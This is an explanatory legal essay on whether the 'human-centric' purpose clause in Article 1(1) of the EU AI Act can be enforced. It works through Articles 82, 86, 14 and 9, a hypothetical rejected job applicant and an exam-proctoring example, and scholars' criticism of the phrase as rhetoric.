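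The July 2026 amendments moved some complaints to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the amending regulation, shows that the Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can act on an Article 85 complaint or on its own initiative. A national authority can also ask it to look into a suspected infringement, but the request must specify "the provisions of this Regulation that have allegedly been infringed". The Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers. A request that named only Article 1(1) would meet the formal requirement, but the Office would almost certainly decline to use its powers.

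Article 82 comes closest to enforcing a purpose. It applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health or safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection" (quoted in RGPD's *Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). The market surveillance authority must then require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The member state informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measures are justified (European Commission, *Article 82*).

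Under Article 82, a company can satisfy every technical requirement and still have to change its product. An advocate of the purpose clause could argue that human-centric AI is one of the "other aspects of public interest protection" that the article covers. The argument has some basis, because those words are open and Article 1(1) is an obvious place to look for the interests that the Act protects. But a court would find better candidates in the same sentence of Article 1(1), which also lists democracy, the rule of law and the environment. An AI system can damage each of those, whereas "human-centric" describes the kind of AI that the Act is meant to promote. And because Article 82 applies to systems that comply, the authority could require corrective measures but would have no breach of the requirements to fine.

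Before acting, the authority has to consult the national body that protects the relevant rights. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025), one such body, describes this as joint supervision. The arrangement could become complicated where there are many such bodies, and Lewis and colleagues count nine in Ireland. They also treat the role of market surveillance authorities in identifying breaches of fundamental rights as an open question.

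### A rejected applicant's complaint

The high-risk duties for recruitment systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Suppose that in January 2028 a software company launches a system that ranks job applications, and Ana applies for a warehouse supervisor job at a private retailer that uses it. The system gives her a low score, a recruiter approves the ranking, and the retailer rejects her. The system meets all the Act's requirements, but Ana complains that it isn't human-centric because it reduced her twelve years of work to a number.

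She sends the complaint to the market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office if the company built the system on its own general-purpose model. If she cites only Article 1(1), the authority can answer that the article imposes no duty on the company, and the authority can't fine the company. Article 82 doesn't help her yet because a low score alone is not a risk to a fundamental right.

Ana then uses Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. She learns that the system lowers the scores of applicants with career breaks. Women take more career breaks than men to care for children, so the system may discriminate indirectly on grounds of sex. This gives the authority grounds to investigate under Article 82. If it finds a risk to the right to non-discrimination, it must order the company to correct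 the system, even though the company has met its duties under the Act. The order would help future applicants but would not give Ana the job or any compensation.

The result would be different if the company had classified its system as not high-risk, because Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warns in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. This loophole should be fairly narrow for Ana, since a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

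Article 27 may leave another gap in her protection. It requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary retailer doesn't have to carry out the assessment. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* overstates the duty by describing it as mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems.

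To get compensation, Ana has to sue the retailer in a national court. Her claim would rest on national equality law, which implements EU directives, and on Article 21 of the Charter if that law proved inadequate. Once she presented facts suggesting discrimination, the retailer would have to prove there was none, perhaps by showing that the ranking served a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A separate claim that the retailer breached Article 1(1) would only add legal costs. If the authority had refused to act, she might instead challenge the refusal in an administrative court, though her right to bring the case would depend largely on national rules.

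Either court could refer a question to the Court of Justice, which would leave the national court to decide the dispute. If the national court asked whether Article 1(1) requires recruitment systems to be human-centric, the Court would probably answer that the article states an aim and imposes no such obligation. A better question would be whether a "risk to fundamental rights" in Article 82(1), read in the light of Article 1(1) and Article 21 of the Charter, includes indirect discrimination by a system that meets the technical requirements. The Court could use the purpose clause to help justify answering yes. It would most likely quote the words on a high level of protection of fundamental rights, and Ana could win without any judge deciding what "human-centric" means.

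### Practice so far

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, opens by repeating the aims of Article 1(1), including human-centric AI, as its overarching objective. Its commitments follow the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so a company that signs the code promises specific steps on transparency, copyright and safety.

Commission staff do not always use the phrase "human-centric" when they describe the Act's objectives. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the objectives as innovation and the uptake of AI, together with a high level of protection, without the phrase. Irina Orssich, a Commission official who worked on the legislation, does the same in her chapter of the volume that von Ungern-Sternberg co-edited, writing in a personal capacity. A page later, she uses "human-centric approach" to describe something the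 AI Office promotes internationally. Officials would probably not omit the phrase from a summary if they thought it determined what companies must do, though neither text is a legal ruling.

In 2026, lawmakers amended Article 5 to prohibit AI systems that produce fake nude images of real people, with effect from 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the aim of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" in its first recital, but recital 11 justifies the prohibition by the victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life. Recital 11 also says that the amendment pursues the Act's objectives and clarifies companies' obligations. A defender of the purpose clause could argue that the word "clarifies" implies such systems were already suspect. But lawmakers evidently did not want to rely on the Act's general aims to remove these systems from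 the market, even though the systems clearly conflict with the human-centric aim.

The Court of Justice has dealt with automated decisions under the GDPR, as in the Austrian credit case. The first generative AI case to reach it concerns press publishers' rights, not whether chatbots are human-centric. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, concluded in November 2026 that chatbots may infringe those rights when they use online press articles to answer users in real time. His opinion does not bind the Court. A case like Ana's, about a recruitment system that meets the high-risk requirements, cannot arise before December 2027.

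## The criticism that the phrase is rhetoric, and the replies

The Court of Justice has not ruled on the purpose clause, so most of the debate about it is among scholars, several of whom regard "human-centric" as rhetoric. Some find the phrase too vague to apply. Others think the law is really about markets and product safety, so the phrase misdescribes it. A further objection is that the aims in Article 1(1) conflict, so both sides of a dispute can quote them.

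### A phrase too vague to apply

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the High-Level Expert Group that defined the human-centric approach in 2019, dislikes the term. In *The European Legislation on AI*, Floridi (2021) calls it "anachronistic" and the idea "both trivially true and dangerously ambiguous". The idea is trivially true because any technology ought to serve people, but the term is ambiguous because it could also mean "anthropocentric", which Floridi associates with humanity treating the whole natural world as its servant.

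Floridi wrote a month after the Commission published its proposal, which had no purpose clause, and he thought "the underlying vision is sound". The final Article 1(1) meets part of his complaint by mentioning environmental protection. His point about triviality still holds, and it is more serious for a lawyer because a legal standard has to rule something out, and most companies would say that their product serves people.

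Krištofík finds that EU documents use "human-centric" inconsistently, which he calls "definitional instability". In one passage of the Expert Group's guidelines, human-centric AI serves humanity and the common good. Another passage is about the moral primacy of the human being, and a third is about design that leaves "meaningful opportunity for human choice". A 2019 Commission communication adds diversity at every stage of development, and treats the approach as both a condition of public trust and a result of it. Krištofík points out that nobody knows what type of diversity would be enough, or at which stage.

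Krištofík also reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the glossaries in European and international policy documents and chose the Expert Group's definition as the most useful for policymaking. This limits the instability, because a judge would have an obvious, though vague, definition to use.

Krištofík thinks better drafting would not solve the problem. He writes from a posthumanist position, which questions the sharp line that Western law draws between humans and everything else. In his view, the EU documents assume a rational, self-determining individual opposed to the machine, and this assumption no longer fits the technology. He cites Floridi's word "anachronistic" in support, although Floridi was worried about the environment.

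Krištofík still considers the phrase important for interpreting the Act, and he proposes a new reading of Article 14, on human oversight. Under this reading, oversight would mean that everyone involved with a system shares accountability for it, through developers' transparency duties and continuous monitoring, and would not depend on one person approving each output. A court could accept those measures in addition to oversight by individual people, but could hardly accept them as a substitute, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. His proposal also shows that the phrase settles little, since the phrase is compatible with both strict human control and a theory that doubts whether such control makes sense.

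Courts can apply a vague term. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to process personal data "fairly", which is hardly more precise than "human-centric", but courts and authorities can apply it because fairness is a condition that processing has to meet. Article 1(1) of the AI Act sets no such condition, which is a bigger obstacle to enforcing it than the vagueness the critics complain about.

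### What Article 14 turns into a duty

Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), human-computer interaction researchers at the University of Lübeck, are more optimistic about the phrase. In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, they read the Act as protecting humanistic values through transparency, explainability and people's ability to understand and control AI systems. They argue that people can oversee a system only as far as they perceive, understand and predict how it processes information.

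This gives the idea some testable content. For example, researchers could ask recruiters to predict which applicants a ranking tool will mark down, or plant errors in its output and count how many the recruiters catch. It also means that a provider could not make its system human-centric just by adding 200 pages to the manual. Calero Valdez and colleagues warn that large amounts of information can persuade users to accept a result without checking it.

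Article 14 makes part of this compulsory. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. For AI in products such as medical devices, these duties apply only from 2 August 2028, eight months later than for recruitment software.

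If the software had given the recruiter who approved Ana's low score no way to question scores or move applicants up, the provider would have breached Article 14. An authority could then fine the provider without mentioning Article 1(1).

Article 14's duty leaves out much of what people might mean by "human-centric". It gives powers to the retailer's staff but not to Ana, who can't use it to insist that the recruiter read her letter. It doesn't stop the retailer from dismissing nine of its ten recruiters and leaving the last one to supervise the software. It also doesn't cover the well-being of society or future generations, both of which the Expert Group included. Because it applies only to high-risk systems, it doesn't require the provider of an ordinary companion chatbot to let anyone oversee the conversations. The provider must still make sure that users know they are talking to AI, and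 must not manipulate them in the ways that Article 5 prohibits.

The wording of the duty itself leaves much open to argument. Calero Valdez and colleagues concede that transparency and human oversight are "still underdefined concepts". For instance, they note that providers of high-risk systems must give information about accuracy and limitations, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed it must be. Krištofík adds that many machine-learning systems are too opaque for the kind of control envisaged.

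So their reply partly replaces the vagueness of "human-centric" with the vagueness of "effectively". That is still progress in legal terms, because once a provider has a duty to make effective oversight possible, a court hearing a dispute about that duty has to decide what "effectively" means, and it can consult the Act's aims to do so.

### A market law with a human label

The Italian lawyer Enrico Pelino (2024) argues in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni* that the Act does not live up to the phrase. He thinks a law that opens this way should give individuals a set of rights strong enough to balance the power of the technology. He compares the Act with the GDPR, which has a recital stating that data processing should serve mankind. In his view, the GDPR's articles put that recital into effect through a long list of rights, three provisions on remedies and one on compensation.

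Pelino finds only two rights for individuals in the AI Act, the right to complain and the right to an explanation, and considers both too narrow. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems in the listed areas. People can use it only against the deployer, which may know little about how the provider built the system. The Act has no provision on compensation. Article 3 defines the provider, deployer, importer and distributor but not the person affected, although Parliament had proposed a definition. The July 2026 amendments did not add one. Pelino concludes that the Act is anthropocentric "but without the anthropos", the Greek word for a human being.

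His strongest example is software that infers people's emotions. Recital 44 acknowledges that these systems have limited reliability, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures. Yet the Act prohibits them only in workplaces and education. It treats other uses as high-risk but lawful, so a shop could use one on its customers if it met the requirements.

The purpose clause cannot fill most of these gaps, because there is no article to interpret. Pelino identifies one gap that interpretation could narrow. The right to an explanation depends on a "decision", which the Act doesn't define, and he finds the line between a decision and a recommendation hard to draw. He suggests looking to the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. He expects such efforts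 to be uncertain and costly. He also counts Article 14 among the Act's good provisions, so even he does not think the "human-centric" label is entirely false.

Pelino's complaint is mostly about missing rights. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung, 2025) focuses more on how the existing protections work. The Act borrows its structure from EU product safety law, under which manufacturers of toys or electrical equipment usually check their own products, declare that they comply and attach a CE mark. Providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas can do the same, with no independent check required except for certain biometric systems.

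Smuha and Yeung argue that self-assessment matters more here than it does for toys because the provider also has to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". A company that sells recruitment software may well accept a risk that a job applicant, who bears it, would not. A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by following technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so Smuha and Yeung expect the standards to become binding in practice.

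Critics doubt that technical standards can protect fundamental rights. The committees that write them consist mainly of engineers and computer scientists, and the rules of one standards body call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". An engineer can measure how hot a toaster gets, but no general threshold can settle whether a company may justify treating one group of applicants worse than another, because that depends on the right involved, the company's reason and the circumstances.

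Smuha and Yeung support their scepticism with evidence from other products. One comparison found that over two years toy safety recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Stricter policing could explain part of the difference, since a recall also means that somebody caught the problem. Independent certification can fail too. A German certifier approved the quality management system of the French company PIP without having to inspect its breast implants, which contained industrial silicone. Neither example involves software, but both suggest that a declaration of conformity can be poor evidence of safety.

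The usual reply to this criticism is that a law can both serve the market and protect people. Article 1(1) of the Act names both aims. Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, argues that the EU has come to use its internal-market power to build a "common regulated market", in which public interests such as fundamental rights are part of the rules. Article 114 supports her argument to some extent, since it requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when its market proposals concern health, safety, the environment or consumers, but that list doesn't include fundamental rights.

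Marušić cites the first *Tobacco Advertising* case, in which the Court of Justice made clear that the EU cannot use the internal-market article for a law that has a different real purpose and harmonises the market only incidentally. A court therefore has reason to be cautious, because the more it treats human-centric AI as the Act's overriding purpose, the weaker the Act's main legal basis looks.

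Product safety law also has practical advantages. Hogan and Lasek-Markey (2024), in *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe*, describe it as one of the most established and enforceable areas of EU law. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety law with fundamental rights protection can fail if the Act does not account for the structural differences between them.

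The reply is effective against the claim that a market law can't have a human aim. It is much less effective against Pelino, Smuha and Yeung, who mainly complain that the protections are weak. They make a good case for amending the Act. But even if the protections fall short of the "human-centric" label, that gives a judge no reason to ignore the label when an article is open to two readings.

### One provision, two readings

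The conflict between the Act's aims also causes trouble where an article is open to interpretation. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks and manage them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9(3) limits these risks to those that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. Smuha and Yeung observe that this provision is ambiguous about other risks.

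Suppose a company sells software that watches students during online exams and flags signs of cheating. The software flags students with tics far more often than their classmates. The company tries several fixes, but each makes the software useless at detecting cheating. Can it sell the product?

The students' lawyer would argue that Article 9(3) limits only the risks the provider has to work on. On this reading, a risk that nobody can remove still counts towards whether the system is acceptable, and if the system is unacceptable, the provider can't put it on the market. Smuha and Yeung think the Act's intent suggests this reading. They refer to Article 2, which is about scope, so they presumably mean Article 1. The lawyer could quote Article 1's words on human-centric AI and a high level of protection, and add that software which mistakes a disability for dishonesty offers neither.

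The company would reply that a risk it can't reduce falls outside Article 9. Every detection system makes some errors that engineers can't eliminate, and a provider that had to answer for all of them might never launch anything. That would harm innovation and the internal market, which Article 1(1) also mentions. The company could point out that the Act deals with such risks elsewhere, through human oversight and through Article 82, which lets an authority demand changes to a system that complies but is still dangerous. It could even argue that the disputed phrase supports its case, because the clause is about promoting the *uptake* of human-centric AI.

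If the students' reading is correct, the company has broken the law and risks a fine. If the company's reading is correct, it has not broken the law, and an authority would have to use Article 82 to make it change the software.

The students seem to have the better argument, but mostly for reasons outside Article 1(1). Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk of the system as a whole to be acceptable, and it would be odd to leave out a risk because it cannot be fixed. Article 14(2) directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the other requirements, so the Act doesn't treat them as irrelevant. The Charter's ban on disability discrimination also supports the students' argument. As in *UZ*, the GDPR case about missing records, the stated purpose is consistent with both answers, and the structure of the law does more to decide between them.

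Courts routinely balance conflicting aims, so a clause that contains them can still be used. Hogan and Lasek-Markey expect the Court of Justice to apply proportionality here, which broadly means asking whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. In the exam case, the Court might ask whether keeping the software off the market was necessary to protect the students, or whether having a person check every flag would be enough.

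Krištofík argues, more philosophically, that innovation and protection depend on each other and so are not in tension. That may be true in the long run, but a judge couldn't use it to decide whether the company can sell its software next month.

Balancing does not guarantee that rights will prevail. Hogan and Lasek-Markey draw a parallel with *Laval* (2007), which arose when Swedish trade unions blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company sign a collective agreement. The Court acknowledged that the European Community had "not only an economic but also a social purpose", but ruled against the unions. Hogan and Lasek-Markey think the Court treated the social purpose as secondary, and they fear similar difficulties under the AI Act, whose main legal basis is also the internal market.

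They would strengthen the side of rights by having the Court interpret the Act in light of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values, including human dignity, equality and democracy. Their example is AI systems designed to influence elections. The Charter's voting rights cover only European Parliament and municipal elections, so someone challenging a system used in a national election would probably need to invoke the value of democracy as well. They also mention the Expert Group's principles as a guide, but they don't rely on the word "human-centric" to decide anything.

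They also see signs in recent labour cases that the Court is moving away from the market-centred approach of *Laval*. If so, the students with tics have a better chance in court than the Swedish unions had. Floridi's and Krištofík's conceptual analyses can't confirm or refute this, because it is a prediction about how judges will rule.
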